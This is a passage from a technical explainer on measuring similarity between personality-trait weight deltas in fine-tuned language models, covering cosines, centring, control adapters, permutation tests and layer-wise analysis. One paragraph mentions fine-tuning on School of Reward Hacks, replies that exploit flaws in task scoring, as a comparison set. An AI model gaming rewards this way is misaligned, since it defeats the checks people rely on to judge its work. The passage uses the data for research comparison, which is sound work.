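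They attribute the overlap to the shared dialogue training. If that common part alone produced a cosine of 0.3, it would account for 30% of each delta's squared length. The low and high versions could still oppose each other in the remaining 70%.

Their subtraction experiment supports this explanation. They subtracted each delta from the starting model at full strength, hoping to produce the opposite trait, and scored the results from 1 to 5.

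| Trait | Starting model | High-trait delta subtracted | Low-trait delta subtracted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Openness | 4.24 | 2.28 | 3.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.65 | 2.76 | 3.22 |
| Extraversion | 2.80 | 1.35 | 2.75 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 2.60 | 3.60 |
| Neuroticism | 2.57 | 1.30 | 1.75 |

Sun and colleagues write that subtracting a low-trait delta increased the score, but it did so only relative to subtracting the high-trait delta. All ten scores are below the starting model's, which is hard to explain if each delta contains only its trait.

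If the common part and the trait part have separate effects, and the trait effects of the high and low versions are equal and opposite, then the average effect of the two subtractions is the common effect, and half the difference between them is the trait effect. For openness, the common effect is a drop of 1.38 points and the trait effect is 0.58 points. The common effect is also larger than the trait effect for the other four traits, though only slightly for extraversion (0.75 against 0.70).

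This calculation is rough because behaviour is not linear in the weights. The lower scores may also partly reflect how the judge scored evasive answers, since the models produced disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings" after subtraction. Sun and colleagues conclude that subtraction removed general conversational ability along with the trait. Training a delta on ordinary dialogue with no target trait would test this explanation more directly. If it is right, that delta's cosine with the ten trait deltas should also be around 0.3.

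### Why some opposites have negative cosines

Baines and colleagues used the same starting model and found a different pattern. Each of their five amplifiers had a negative cosine with its suppressor. Some other pairs had high cosines, which they thought might indicate shared behaviour. *Persona Cartography* also reports that their adapters combine approximately additively, which fits a smaller overlap.

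Deltas trained by one recipe probably resemble each other because of the training objective. Each step of supervised fine-tuning moves the weights to make the training replies more likely. The replies of an outgoing and a reserved character differ in some ways but share a language, a format and a conversational manner, so training on either set moves the weights partly in the same direction.

By contrast, a DPO step at the start of training is proportional to

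∇ log π(preferred reply) − ∇ log π(rejected reply),

where π is the probability that the model assigns to a reply and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. Anything that contributes equally to both terms cancels. Swapping the two replies reverses the sign of the whole expression, so an amplifier and a suppressor trained on the same pairs in opposite order would start in exactly opposite directions.

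Real data are less tidy because amplifiers and suppressors are trained on separate pairs. A consistent difference between preferred and rejected replies also survives the subtraction. If a stronger teacher model writes every preferred reply and the student writes every rejected one, the difference between the two models' writing affects every delta. Baines and colleagues avoid this difference by having the teacher write both replies in each pair. With these pairs, their principal component analysis placed amplifiers and suppressors on opposite sides of the starting model along the first four components. This didn't happen in versions of the pipeline without teacher-written pairs.

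The 134-trait project trained one set of traits in two stages, first with DPO and then with supervised fine-tuning, so the two objectives can be compared on the same traits. The raw cosines below come from the persona-curvature wiki. The adjusted values estimate q, the cosine between the trait parts, using each stage's mean cosine as s (about 0.07 in stage one and 0.145 in stage two).

| Pairs within a Big Five dimension | DPO, raw | DPO, adjusted | Imitation, raw | Imitation, adjusted |
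| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same end | 0.245 | 0.19 | 0.191 | 0.05 |
| Opposite ends | −0.081 | −0.16 | 0.123 | −0.03 |

After imitation training, opposite-end pairs have a positive cosine only because of the shared component. After adjusting for it, their cosine is slightly negative. But the shared component doesn't explain the whole change. The adjusted gap between same-end and opposite-end pairs also shrinks, from about 0.35 to 0.08, so the contrast between the traits is weaker in stage two.

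This comparison can't isolate the effect of the objective, because the two stages used different texts and stage two started from models that had already learned the trait. Supervised fine-tuning on only the preferred replies from stage one would separate the effect of the objective from these differences. Comparing Sun and colleagues with Baines and colleagues has similar problems, since one group apparently trained all the weights and the other trained LoRA adapters on different data.

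Preference training doesn't make the recipe neutral either. In one test, Baines and colleagues' control adapter still changed how often the model apologised after a user wrongly told it that it had made a mistake, and the change was almost as large as the agreeableness amplifier's. They suspect that the control's instruction not to vary on any of the five traits caused this, though something else in the pipeline could be responsible.

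They also found that the last of ten principal components cleanly separated the starting model from all ten trait adapters, and wondered whether it represented a bias from the pipeline. The separation alone is not evidence of a bias, because it can appear even when the deltas share nothing. Ten orthogonal deltas of equal length all have the same positive coordinate along their average, while the starting model is at zero. That direction has the smallest variance of the ten, so it becomes the last component. When Baines and colleagues tried to improve their adapters by shifting them along this component, the adapters lost their traits.

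### Deltas with a shared training history

Deltas can also share a part because one training run continued from another. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACLArena*, trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics, then search, then e-commerce tasks and finally instruction following. They calculated each stage's delta relative to the original model, so every later delta included the changes from all earlier stages.

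The e-commerce and instruction-following deltas had a cosine of 0.98 with each other. The search delta had a cosine of 0.57 with each of them and 0.22 with the mathematics delta. The mathematics delta had a cosine of only about 0.08 with the e-commerce and instruction-following deltas. Wang and colleagues then isolated the change that reinforcement learning made within each stage, and the cosines between these changes were at most 0.004 in absolute value. They warn against taking the large cosines as a sign that the tasks are similar.

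The cosine of 0.98 follows from the deltas' lengths. If a new increment is orthogonal to all earlier ones, the cosine between the old and new deltas is the old length divided by the new one. A cosine of 0.98 then means 96% of the final delta's squared length was there before the instruction-following stage. By the same rule, the cosine between mathematics and e-commerce should be 0.22 × 0.57 = 0.13. The measured 0.08 is lower, perhaps because later training undid some of the earlier change.

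The figure of 0.004 covers only the reinforcement learning. Training for both search and e-commerce began with supervised fine-tuning, which Wang and colleagues describe as producing broader and more directionally consistent updates. The supervised updates could therefore resemble each other more than the reinforcement learning updates do.

Personality deltas can be nested in the same way. In the 134-trait project, the stage-one delta makes up about half of a released persona's squared length, so the cosine between the stage-one delta and the released persona should be about √0.5, or 0.71. The persona-curvature wiki reports a predicted cosine of 0.7068, based on the exact lengths, and a measured mean of 0.7069.

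### Removing the shared component

A delta trained on data without a trait is a useful control to compare other deltas with. A reviewer quoted in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) asked for such a control in an AI-written paper on personas in weight space, which had compared its deltas only with random orthogonal directions. Subtracting the control from the other deltas is an obvious way to try to remove the similarity that comes from a shared recipe, but it can make the problem worse.

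A control delta has a part it shares with the other deltas and a part of its own, and subtracting the control from the other deltas puts its own part into every result. If all deltas, including the control, have length 1 and pairwise cosine s, then after subtraction the inner product of any two results is s − 2s + 1 = 1 − s, and each result has squared length 2 − 2s. The cosine between any two results is therefore 0.5 for any s below 1.

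The 134-trait project's figures give nearly the same result. Subtracting one neutral delta from the second-stage deltas would raise their mean cosine from 0.145 to about 0.52. Averaging several neutral deltas first helps if their individual parts are unrelated, but the project's five had a mean cosine of 0.56 with one another, so subtracting their average would still leave a mean cosine of about 0.40.

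The neutral deltas had content of their own. Every one of them was closer to "unemotional" than to any other of the 134 trait deltas, which is not surprising because their constitution included the phrase "neither warm nor cold". It is safer to leave the deltas as they are and compare the trait–control cosines with the trait–trait cosines, as with the 0.118 and 0.145 above.

Subtracting a suppressor's delta from an amplifier's removes whatever part the two share. *The Assistant Axis* used a similar contrast on activations, building 240 trait vectors by subtracting the average activations under prompts that discouraged a trait from those under prompts that encouraged it. For LoRA deltas, the amplifier and suppressor need the same initialisation seed, or their common parts won't cancel. Subtraction also combines the two deltas into one vector, which can't be used to test whether they were opposites.

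Researchers with no control can subtract the average of the set from each delta. *Personality in weight space* does the equivalent by double-centring the table of inner products, which means subtracting each row and column average and adding back the overall average (see "The exact Gram, the factor analysis, and the controls"). In stage one this changed the pattern little, and the cosines before and after correlated at 0.956.

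Centring has a side effect that is easily mistaken for a finding. The centred deltas add up to zero, so they can't all be unrelated. For n deltas of equal length and equal pairwise cosine s, each inner product after centring is −(1 − s)/n and each squared length is (n − 1)(1 − s)/n. The cosine is therefore

−1 / (n − 1),

regardless of s. This is only −0.0075 for 134 deltas, but it is −0.11 for ten and −0.25 for five. Two centred deltas always have a cosine of −1. In a set of ten, a centred cosine of −0.1 between extraversion and neuroticism is therefore no evidence that the traits oppose each other, and a cosine of zero is slightly higher than expected.

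The average also depends on which traits are in the set. If eight of ten traits were forms of warmth, subtracting the average would remove much of the warmth and hide a real similarity between those eight deltas. Adding or dropping traits can change every centred cosine, even though the deltas stay the same.

Projecting out a direction removes from each delta only as much of that direction as the delta contains, whereas centring subtracts the same vector from every delta. Projection is preferable when the amounts differ. If the direction is the set's average, the remainders still add up to zero, as they do after centring, so the negative bias stays. When the 134-trait project projected out the average direction in stage two, the mean cosine fell from 0.145 to −0.0075, almost exactly −1/133.

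After centring, the stage-two cosines varied only about a quarter as much as those of stage one, but the two sets correlated at 0.81, so the remaining pattern was not noise. A factor analysis of the stage-two deltas gave almost the same result with and without the projection, because it already included double-centring. The project bases its claims about trait structure on what remains after the shared direction is removed because, as *Weight-space geometry of the 134-adapter zoo* explains, a large shared direction can dominate every cosine.

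The leading principal direction of the uncentred deltas is not always a good estimate of their shared component. In stage two, it nearly matches the average direction, accounting for 15.3% of the squared length compared with 15.1% for the average. In stage one, the figures are 12.7% and 7.9%, so the leading direction must contain something besides the average, most likely a contrast between groups of traits. Projecting it out in stage one would delete part of the structure that the analysis was meant to find.

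## The baselines a cosine must be compared with

Removing the shared component makes cosines easier to compare, but it doesn't show how large a cosine between two traits must be to be meaningful. To judge that, researchers need comparison deltas that differ from the trait deltas in a known way. The table lists six, roughly from least to most strict.

| Comparison | What it keeps | Explanation it can rule out |
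| --- | --- | --- |
| Same trait, data in a new order | Everything except the order | A low cosine is only training noise |
| Neutral control | The recipe, without a target trait | The recipe alone makes deltas similar |
| Non-personality task | The recipe, with a different target | Learning any consistent behaviour makes deltas similar |
| Opposite end of the trait | The recipe and the topic | Deltas are similar because they share a topic |
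| Shuffled preferences | The same prompts and replies, with no consistent direction | The texts create the pattern whichever reply the training favours |
| Intact data, wrong trait names | All the training data | Any set of personality deltas would fit the trait labels as well |

Retraining the same trait gives the highest cosine that two deltas could reasonably reach. The other five baselines show how much similarity or apparent structure can arise for reasons other than the trait. All six need the same initialisation seed as the trait deltas, because a new seed shrinks every LoRA cosine to a few hundredths or less.

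### The same trait trained twice

*The 100-trait sweep on Qwen2.5-3B* provides the clearest ceiling. The team retrained five traits, one from each Big Five dimension (warm, anxious, organized, creative and shy), on the same data in a new order, starting each repeat from the same values of A as the original. The average cosine was 0.855 between a trait and its repeat, compared with 0.099 between two different traits.

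We can use the ceiling to correct other cosines for training noise. Suppose each delta has a reproducible part, which every run on that trait learns, and a part specific to one run. If the reproducible part makes up a fraction ρ of the delta's squared length and the run-specific parts are unrelated, two runs on the same trait have a cosine of ρ. The cosine between two different traits is then ρ times the cosine between their reproducible parts, so dividing a measured cosine by ρ estimates what it would be without training noise. Psychologists correct correlations between unreliable tests in much the same way.

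In this sweep, traits at the same end of the same Big Five dimension had a mean cosine of 0.450. Dividing by 0.855 to correct for training noise raises this to 0.53. The same correction raises the mean for two arbitrary traits from 0.099 to 0.12. Training noise therefore lowers the cosines only a little and doesn't explain the low average between different traits.

The correction may be slightly too large. All 100 original adapters were trained on the same prompts in the same order, so they may share effects of that order that the repeats, which used a different order, lack. If so, the correct ceiling for two of the original adapters is above 0.855. Comparing the repeated "warm" adapter with the original adapters for the other 99 traits would test this. If order matters, its cosines should be lower than those of the original "warm" adapter. Five repeats are also too few to show whether some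 traits are harder to reproduce than others.

The 134-trait project has no equivalent measurement for Qwen3.5-4B, because it changed the initialisation and the data order together when it retrained 40 traits. The four neuroticism amplifiers from persona-shattering-lasr may also differ from one another in both. Their cosines with one another averaged about 0.12, which serves as the ceiling for repeated training. Their cosines with adapters trained to lower neuroticism averaged about 0.03, or about a quarter of that ceiling.

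### An AI-written paper on persona geometry

Most claims about trait structure require a same-trait cosine well above the different-trait cosine, but that gap isn't sufficient to establish them. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, describes a case that depended partly on this comparison. They gave an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research question behind *Persona Cartography*, which was not yet public. The agent had six days and $3,000 of model credits to produce a conference paper. Researchers from the original study then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a submission.

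The agent fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and a Llama 3 model, towards five styles: formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical. In its paper, it claimed that cosines were higher between repeated runs on the same trait than between runs on different traits, and that different traits shared little variance. It concluded that the geometry was structured and the directions were identifiable.

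The paper scored 2 out of 6 in review and was rejected. The review didn't dispute the cosines themselves. David Africa, one of the original authors, objected that the traits appeared hand-picked and that the results did not hold when the agent went from five traits to ten. The training texts were small collections that the agent had written or generated itself. The main measure of behaviour was the share of words that came from a list for each trait. This could be circular, because a model trained on cheerful text will use cheerful words. By the paper's own account, changing weights worked no better than steering activations when both methods had the same capacity. The review described the writing as dense and heavily hedged.

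The request for a control trained on general instruction data was only an aside, so the rejection should not be attributed mainly to the missing baseline. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the paper, and had answered the same question themselves by another method. But the missing control is a real gap, because the agent compared against random orthogonal directions, which almost any fine-tuned delta can beat. Adapters trained on recipes and on legal letters, for example, would probably also resemble their own repeats more than each other.

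A separate weakness of the claim about shared variance is that it rests on five dissimilar styles, which the agent's final review described as "near-orthogonal-by-choice". Low cosines between them are weak evidence about styles in general. In the 100-trait sweep, the average of 0.099 combines cosines of about 0.45 for related traits with negative ones for opposites, and a researcher who chose one trait from each dimension could miss both.

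### Neutral, unrelated and opposite training

A neutral control shows how much similarity comes from the training recipe. In stage two of the 134-trait project, the recipe accounted for most of the average cosine between traits. But a neutral constitution gives the model little to learn, so this control cannot show whether *any* strong, consistent target would have the same effect as a trait.

Training on a non-personality task can test that. *Personality in weight space* describes one such experiment. The team fine-tuned the model on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of replies that exploit flaws in how a task is scored, and separately on a matched set of honest replies. Both runs used the same starting values of A as the first-stage trait adapters, so their cosines with those adapters are meaningful. The team gave both models the same blind Big Five assessment.

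The honest set is needed because a delta for reward hacking also contains the effects of the tasks and their format. If the hacking and honest deltas had the same cosine with the delta for "careless", the hacking itself would not be responsible for the similarity, but it might be if only the hacking delta resembled "careless". Cosines with the second-stage trait adapters would be near zero whatever the model had learned, because stage two started from different values of A. The comparison with stage one still mixes two training methods, since the reward-hacking run used supervised fine-tuning and stage one used preference training.

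Opposite traits provide a different check. "Warm" and "cold" adapters both learn from conversations about feelings and relationships. If the deltas mainly recorded that topic, their cosine would be positive. In the Qwen2.5-3B sweep it was usually negative:

| Pair of traits | Mean cosine | With the average delta removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same dimension, same end | 0.450 | 0.375 |
| Same dimension, opposite ends | −0.209 | −0.343 |
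| Different dimensions | 0.095 | −0.014 |

The value of −0.014 is close to the −0.010 that centring 100 unrelated deltas would produce, so after the average is subtracted, traits from different dimensions are nearly unrelated on average. Opposite traits have negative cosines almost as large in magnitude as the positive cosines between related traits.

Before centring, the mean cosine between opposite ends of a dimension was −0.362 for Agreeableness, −0.260 for Intellect, −0.244 for Conscientiousness, −0.119 for Extraversion and −0.032 for Emotional Stability. Even the opposite ends of Emotional Stability are noticeably further apart than unrelated traits, which have a cosine of about 0.1 in this set. This dimension is the least reliable, because Goldberg's list has only six words for its high end and fourteen for its low end.

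A negative cosine between the deltas for opposites shows that the deltas contain a direction as well as a topic, but not where that direction came from. The teacher model wrote a high and a low reply together for every prompt, so the contrast was already in the training pairs.

### Testing whether the pattern follows the trait names

Researchers often want to test a whole similarity matrix, for instance to see whether traits from the same dimension have higher cosines than other traits. They can't treat its entries as independent observations, because each delta affects many of them. With 100 deltas, one unusual adapter can shift 99 of the 4,950 cosines.

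A permutation test keeps the deltas and their cosines fixed, randomly reassigns the trait names among the deltas, and recalculates the statistic, repeating this many times. The p-value is the share of assignments, including the true one, that fit at least as well as the true one. A low p-value means that the true names fit the cosine matrix better than random assignments usually do.

Take five invented deltas, one for each Big Five trait, with these cosines:

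| | Conscientiousness | Emotional Stability | Extraversion | Openness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreeableness | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Conscientiousness | | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Emotional Stability | | | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Extraversion | | | | 0.30 |

Suppose a researcher predicted that Agreeableness, Conscientiousness and Emotional Stability would form one group, and Extraversion and Openness another. The four cosines within the groups average 0.30 and the six between them average 0.10, a difference of 0.20. The prediction fits perfectly in the sense that every cosine within a group is higher than every cosine between groups.

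Five names can be ordered in 120 ways, but order within a group doesn't matter, so there are only ten different groupings, each produced by 12 of the orders. The predicted grouping is the best of the ten. The next best pairs Agreeableness with Conscientiousness and has a difference of only 0.075. The p-value is therefore 12/120, or 0.1. This is the smallest p-value the test can produce, so no result could have met the usual threshold of 0.05.

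A more detailed prediction helps. If the researcher compares the ten cosines with ten different human correlations, each of the 120 orderings of the five traits can give a different result, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/120, or about 0.008. More random shuffles cannot lower it, because they only repeat the same 120 orderings. This leaves little room for trying several statistics. With seven, a Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.05/7, or about 0.007, which five traits cannot reach.

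Adding suppressors doesn't automatically solve the problem. Ten deltas have more than 3.6 million orders, but most of them separate each amplifier from its suppressor. A tiny p-value could then mean only that a trait's amplifier and suppressor point in opposing directions, which is a much weaker finding than a match with human personality. To test the relations between the five traits, the researcher has to move each amplifier together with its suppressor and keep their high and low labels, which leaves 120 orders again.

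For large sets, the number of shuffles limits how small the p-value can be. The permutation tests in *The 100-trait sweep on Qwen2.5-3B* used 10,000 shuffles, so none of them could give a p-value below about 0.0001. With this many traits, even a small difference can be significant, so the size of the difference matters more than the p-value. A significant result also does not establish why the names fit. They could fit because training text for similar words is itself similar, and testing this requires a separate comparison with the text.

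### Shuffled preferences and wrong names

A permutation test changes the names after training, but for the 134-trait project's two control sets, of 100 adapters each, the team changed the data before training. *The null control arms*, in the persona-curvature wiki, describes how the team built them. Both sets kept the prompts in their original order and used the same training program as the real adapters. Their final versions also used the same settings.

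For the shuffled control, the team swapped the replies in exactly half of each trait's pairs, rounded down. If a coin toss had decided each swap, the numbers of swapped and unswapped pairs would typically have differed by around 5% of the total of about 445, leaving some traits with a faint version of their original signal.

In the control with wrong names, every adapter trained on the pairs for a different trait from the one it was named after. For example, the adapter called "active" trained on the pairs for "thrifty", and the one called "cold" trained on the pairs for "pleasant".

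Each dimension has two ends, and the main statistic reverses the sign of the cosine when two traits belong to opposite ends, so a cosine of −0.2 between "warm" and "cold" counts as 0.2. It then takes the average for pairs within one dimension and subtracts the average for pairs from different dimensions. A general contrast between desirable and undesirable traits would raise both averages, so the subtraction helps remove its effect. The team removed the leading direction from each set before calculating the differences below.

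| | Real adapters | Shuffled preferences | Wrong names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of adapters | 134 | 100 | 100 |
| Within minus between dimensions, first control run | 0.1216 | 0.0001 | 0.0075 |
| Within minus between dimensions, corrected run | as above | 0.0001 | 0.0080 |
| p-value (controls: corrected run) | 0.00005 | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Effective dimension, first control run | 25.7 | 99.4 | 23.9 |
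| Effective dimension, corrected run | as above | 99.0 | 24.1 |

In the shuffled control, pairs within a dimension and pairs across dimensions have essentially the same cosine, so the prompts, the vocabulary of the replies and the training program don't produce the signed pattern without a consistent preference in the data. When the trait names are assigned wrongly, the difference is about a fifteenth of the real one. The fit to the Big Five labels therefore depends on which data each adapter was trained on, and other personality data under the same name doesn't give the same fit.

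Before the test, the team registered that they would stop if a control reached a difference of about 0.12 with p below 0.05. This condition was lenient, since a control with half the real effect would not have triggered it. The measured values were so low that even a much stricter condition would not have been triggered.

### Low dimension without the right labels

The adapter sets differ far more in effective dimension than the table's other rows might suggest. The shuffled adapters have an effective dimension of 99 out of a possible 100, so their deltas are almost mutually orthogonal. The real adapters have an effective dimension of about 26, and those with wrong names about 24.

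For n deltas of equal length, effective dimension depends only on n and on m, the average squared cosine between different deltas. The eigenvalues of the cosine matrix add up to n, and their squares add up to the sum of all the squared entries, which is n + n(n − 1)m. The effective dimension is therefore

n² / (n + n(n − 1)m) = n / (1 + (n − 1)m).

The persona-curvature wiki reports a mean of 0.0721 and a standard deviation of 0.1627 for the real cosines. This makes m about 0.032 and the effective dimension 25.7 before the deltas' average is subtracted. The 27.6 given earlier is the effective dimension after subtracting it. Working backwards from the corrected runs, the typical cosine (the square root of m) was about 0.010 for the shuffled adapters and 0.178 for the adapters with wrong names. It was also 0.178 for the real adapters.

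The small gap between 26 and 24 therefore comes from the number of adapters, not from the labels. With 100 adapters and the same typical cosine, the real set would have an effective dimension of 24.2, practically the same as the control's 24.1.

This equality was almost guaranteed. The control adapter called "active" is a retrained copy of the real "thrifty" adapter, from the same seed and data, according to the persona-curvature wiki's *Factor analysis of the null arms*. Renaming deltas doesn't change the cosines between them, so it can't change the effective dimension. This also explains an alarming-looking result in the project's summary, *Personality in weight space*, where 11 principal components of the real adapters exceed those of the shuffled control, but none exceeds those of the control with wrong names. Components don't depend on names, so the control with wrong names could hardly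 have had smaller ones.

The control with wrong names is still useful as a check on the pipeline. The wrong names could have scored well if the trait's name had leaked into training, or if the analysis had used it to arrange the adapters. For other purposes, relabelling the real matrix would give nearly the same information with little extra work.

Low dimension alone is therefore no evidence about traits, because a set of deltas can occupy few directions without matching any of its labels. The project concluded that coherent preference training creates the low-dimensional structure and that the trait determines where each adapter lies within it. The contrast with the shuffled adapters supports the first part for personality data. It doesn't show that every kind of coherent data would create this structure, because both low-dimensional sets used the same collection of trait words. A better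 test would be to train a hundred adapters on unrelated contrasts, such as British versus American spelling or long versus short answers.

The stage-two deltas had a much higher effective dimension than the stage-one deltas, yet the two stages had similar patterns of cosines. A high effective dimension therefore isn't proof of the opposite either.

### Errors in the control runs

Controls are easy to get wrong because they are supposed to match the real adapters in every respect but one. The project had to discard its first 240 control adapters, including the 40 retrained traits, because a default setting gave them a LoRA scaling factor of 16 instead of 2. A check of the training files stopped another attempt because the training machine had the wrong data. Checking only the prompts would have missed this, since the real and altered data contain the same prompts.

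The next set of controls had the right scale but the wrong objective. They used plain DPO, whereas the real adapters had used DPO with a small additional term for imitating the preferred reply and a very small penalty for drifting from the starting model. The team noticed the mismatch on 24 August 2026, while comparing its code with *Persona Cartography*'s. The mismatch favoured the real adapters, because the imitation term adds shared structure and controls trained without it could more easily show none. The team cited the same added structure when it described the mismatch as conservative. This was a serious problem until September, when the team retrained both controls with the right objective, which the persona-curvature wiki had estimated would cost about $82.

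The main differences stayed the same to three decimal places. Two smaller effects remain unexplained.

With the wrong names, the cosine between traits at the same end of a dimension was 0.0174 higher than between traits at opposite ends (p = 0.023), and 0.0177 higher after retraining. The corresponding gap for the real adapters was 0.2393. A p-value this small isn't surprising among the roughly 36 calculated in the project, but the result wasn't dismissed for that reason. The 0.0174 gap and the difference of 0.0080 in the table are largely the same effect, because the signed average within a dimension is roughly half the gap.

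Chance is probably enough to explain the gap. These adapters are close copies of the real ones, so their wrong names are effectively one random relabelling of the real matrix, and about one relabelling in forty will have a p-value of 0.023 or less. Retraining doesn't test this, because it used the same wrong names and so repeated the same relabelling. Applying a few thousand other relabellings to the real matrix would show how often such gaps arise, with no further training.

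The team clustered the adapters without using the labels, then scored how well the clusters matched the Big Five, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. The real adapters scored 0.099. The shuffled adapters scored 0.004 at first, but 0.060 (p = 0.001) after retraining with the right objective. The real adapters' score is therefore weak evidence of trait structure, because adapters without a consistent trait direction scored more than half as high.

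The imitation term may explain why the clustering changed and the signed difference did not. After shuffling, half of the replies that the model imitates are in character and half are the opposite, so the direction cancels but the topic remains. Adapters for "organized" and "disorganized" would both learn to talk about tidiness, which could place them in the same cluster without giving them any signed relation. The project hasn't tested this explanation.

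According to the persona-curvature wiki's *From the conversation*, the control sets exist only for stage one. Stage two used supervised fine-tuning, which has no rejected replies to swap. The closest equivalent is to train each delta on an equal mixture of text from the high and low ends of a trait. Sun and colleagues' dialogues already come in high and low versions, so five such deltas would be easy to train. If the cosines between them were still around 0.3, the direction of the traits could not be the cause.

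## Comparing deltas layer by layer

Two deltas may match closely in some layers and point in opposite directions in others, and a single cosine over the whole deltas can hide this. Researchers can look for such differences by computing a separate cosine for each layer, or for each weight matrix (module) within a layer.

### How layer cosines add up

The inner product of two flattened deltas is a sum over all the weights, so it is also the sum of the inner products within each layer. Let uₗ and vₗ be the parts of u and v that belong to layer l. Their inner product is ‖uₗ‖ ‖vₗ‖ cos(uₗ, vₗ). Adding these up and dividing by the total lengths gives

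cos(u, v) = Σ wₗ · cos(uₗ, vₗ), where wₗ = ‖uₗ‖ ‖vₗ‖ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The global cosine is therefore a weighted sum of the layer cosines, and a layer's weight depends on how much the two training runs changed it. Take an invented model with four layers:

| Layer | Weight | Cosine | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.40 | −0.25 | −0.10 |
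| 4 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Whole delta | 0.95 | | 0.03 |

Layer 1 has a cosine of 0.6 but adds only 0.03 to the global cosine, because training barely changed that layer. Layers 2 and 3 changed much more, but their contributions cancel. Someone who saw only the global cosine of 0.03 would probably conclude that the deltas were unrelated.

The unweighted average of the four layer cosines is 0.15, five times the global cosine. Papers that report a "layer-wise" or "average" cosine should therefore specify the layer weights.

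The weights add up to 1 only if each layer has the same share of both deltas' squared length. Otherwise they add up to less, and the global cosine can't exceed their total. For example, one delta might have 90% of its squared length in the first half of the network, and the other might have 90% in the second half. Each half then has a weight of √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, so the global cosine can't exceed 0.6 even if the directions match perfectly in both halves.

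Layer cosines cost almost nothing to compute, since researchers only have to save each module's inner product before adding them up.

### A baseline for each module

A cosine of 0.1 can be remarkable in one module and ordinary in another, partly because modules differ in size. Deltas can differ in fewer directions in a small matrix, so the cosines between unrelated deltas tend to vary more.

Width also matters when LoRA adapters start from different seeds, because the shrinkage factor r/d depends on the number of columns. In each feed-forward block (MLP) of Qwen3.5-4B, the gate and up matrices have 2,560 columns, and the down matrix has roughly four times as many. At rank 64, r/d is 0.025 for gate and up and about 0.006 for down. Two runs on the same trait should therefore have a cosine about four times lower in the down matrix, even if training was equally consistent in all three matrices.

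The shared component may also vary with depth. If it made up half of each delta's squared length in one layer and a tenth in another, unrelated traits would have cosines of about 0.5 in the first and 0.1 in the second. A researcher who compared both layers with a single neutral baseline would wrongly conclude that traits overlap mainly in the first. The neutral control therefore has to come from the same module as the trait deltas. This takes no new training, because existing control deltas can also be split by module.

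Testing many modules also produces false positives. With 248 modules and a threshold of p < 0.05, about 12 would pass by chance even if none had trait structure. A Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/248, or about 0.0002, which a test on five traits cannot reach.

A less demanding way to correct for this is to shuffle the trait names, recalculate the statistic in every module under the same shuffled names, and keep the largest value. The researcher repeats this many times to see how large the maximum across 248 modules tends to be by chance, then compares the real maximum with those results. Before taking each maximum, the researcher needs to put the modules on a common scale, for example by dividing each module's statistic by its standard deviation across the shuffles. This method accounts for the correlation between modules and requires only p < 0.05 for the maximum, so even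 a set of five traits could pass.

Picking one layer in advance avoids the correction only if the choice doesn't depend on the result. In *Learning Task Mixtures from Task Affinities*, Chanda, Sureka and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning tasks using only the "most informative" layer, chosen by analysing the task vectors themselves. The cosines were low and nearly uniform, and they concluded that cosine similarity was poor at distinguishing tasks. If they had found strong structure in that layer, the selection could have exaggerated it.

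That conclusion may be too broad. To save computation, Chanda and colleagues also compressed the layer with a random projection, which adds an error of about 1/√k to a small cosine when k numbers remain. With 1,000 numbers, the error would be about 0.03, enough to make small cosines hard to tell apart. Another layer might also have shown a clearer pattern.

### Subspace overlap

A cosine treats a matrix as a long list of numbers. Subspace overlap instead compares the directions in which two updates act. It relies on singular value decomposition, which writes an update as a sum of simple pieces,

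ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

in order of decreasing strength σ. Each piece responds to one pattern v in the layer's input and changes the output along one direction u. The v's are the right singular vectors and the u's the left singular vectors. Both sets consist of mutually orthogonal vectors of length 1.

To calculate the overlap between two updates of the same module:

1. Decompose both updates.
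2. Take the first k right singular vectors of each update as the columns of two matrices, V₁ and V₂. Each matrix has d rows, one for each input dimension.
3. Multiply them to get M = V₁ᵀV₂, a k × k table of inner products.
4. Find the singular values of M, which are the cosines of the principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle that remains among directions orthogonal to that first pair, and so on.
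5. Square these k cosines and average them. This is the same as adding up the squared entries of M and dividing by k.

The overlap is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 for identical ones. For example, a floor and a wall are perpendicular planes that share a line. Their principal angles are 0 and 90 degrees, so their overlap is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

Even random subspaces overlap somewhat. Each squared entry of M averages 1/d, and there are k² entries, so dividing their sum by k gives an expected overlap of k/d. With k = 5 and d = 2,560, this is about 0.002. For two random planes in three dimensions it is 2/3, so the floor and the wall overlap less than expected by chance.

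The chance level is different for LoRA adapters that start from the same seed. If training barely moves A, all the adapters' right singular vectors lie in the r-dimensional subspace spanned by its rows, and the chance level is k/r instead of k/d. At rank 64 with k = 5, this is 0.078, 40 times the usual value. With k = 64, the overlap would be close to 1 for any two traits. Left singular vectors don't have this problem because they depend on B, which starts at zero.

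Subspace overlap can show a relation between two updates that cosine similarity doesn't detect. Two updates may respond to the same input pattern but change the output in orthogonal directions, so their cosine is 0 but the overlap of their right singular vectors is 1. For instance, adapters for "warm" and "anxious" might both respond to a mention of a friend in trouble but change the output differently.

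Overlap also ignores the sign of an update and the relative size of its directions. Reversing an update leaves its subspaces unchanged, so an amplifier and a suppressor that were exact opposites would have an overlap of 1, the same as two copies of one adapter. If the first direction contains 90% of an update's squared length and the fifth only 1%, both count equally. Overlap can therefore supplement the cosine but can't replace it, especially for traits with two ends.

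### Overlap between dialogue games

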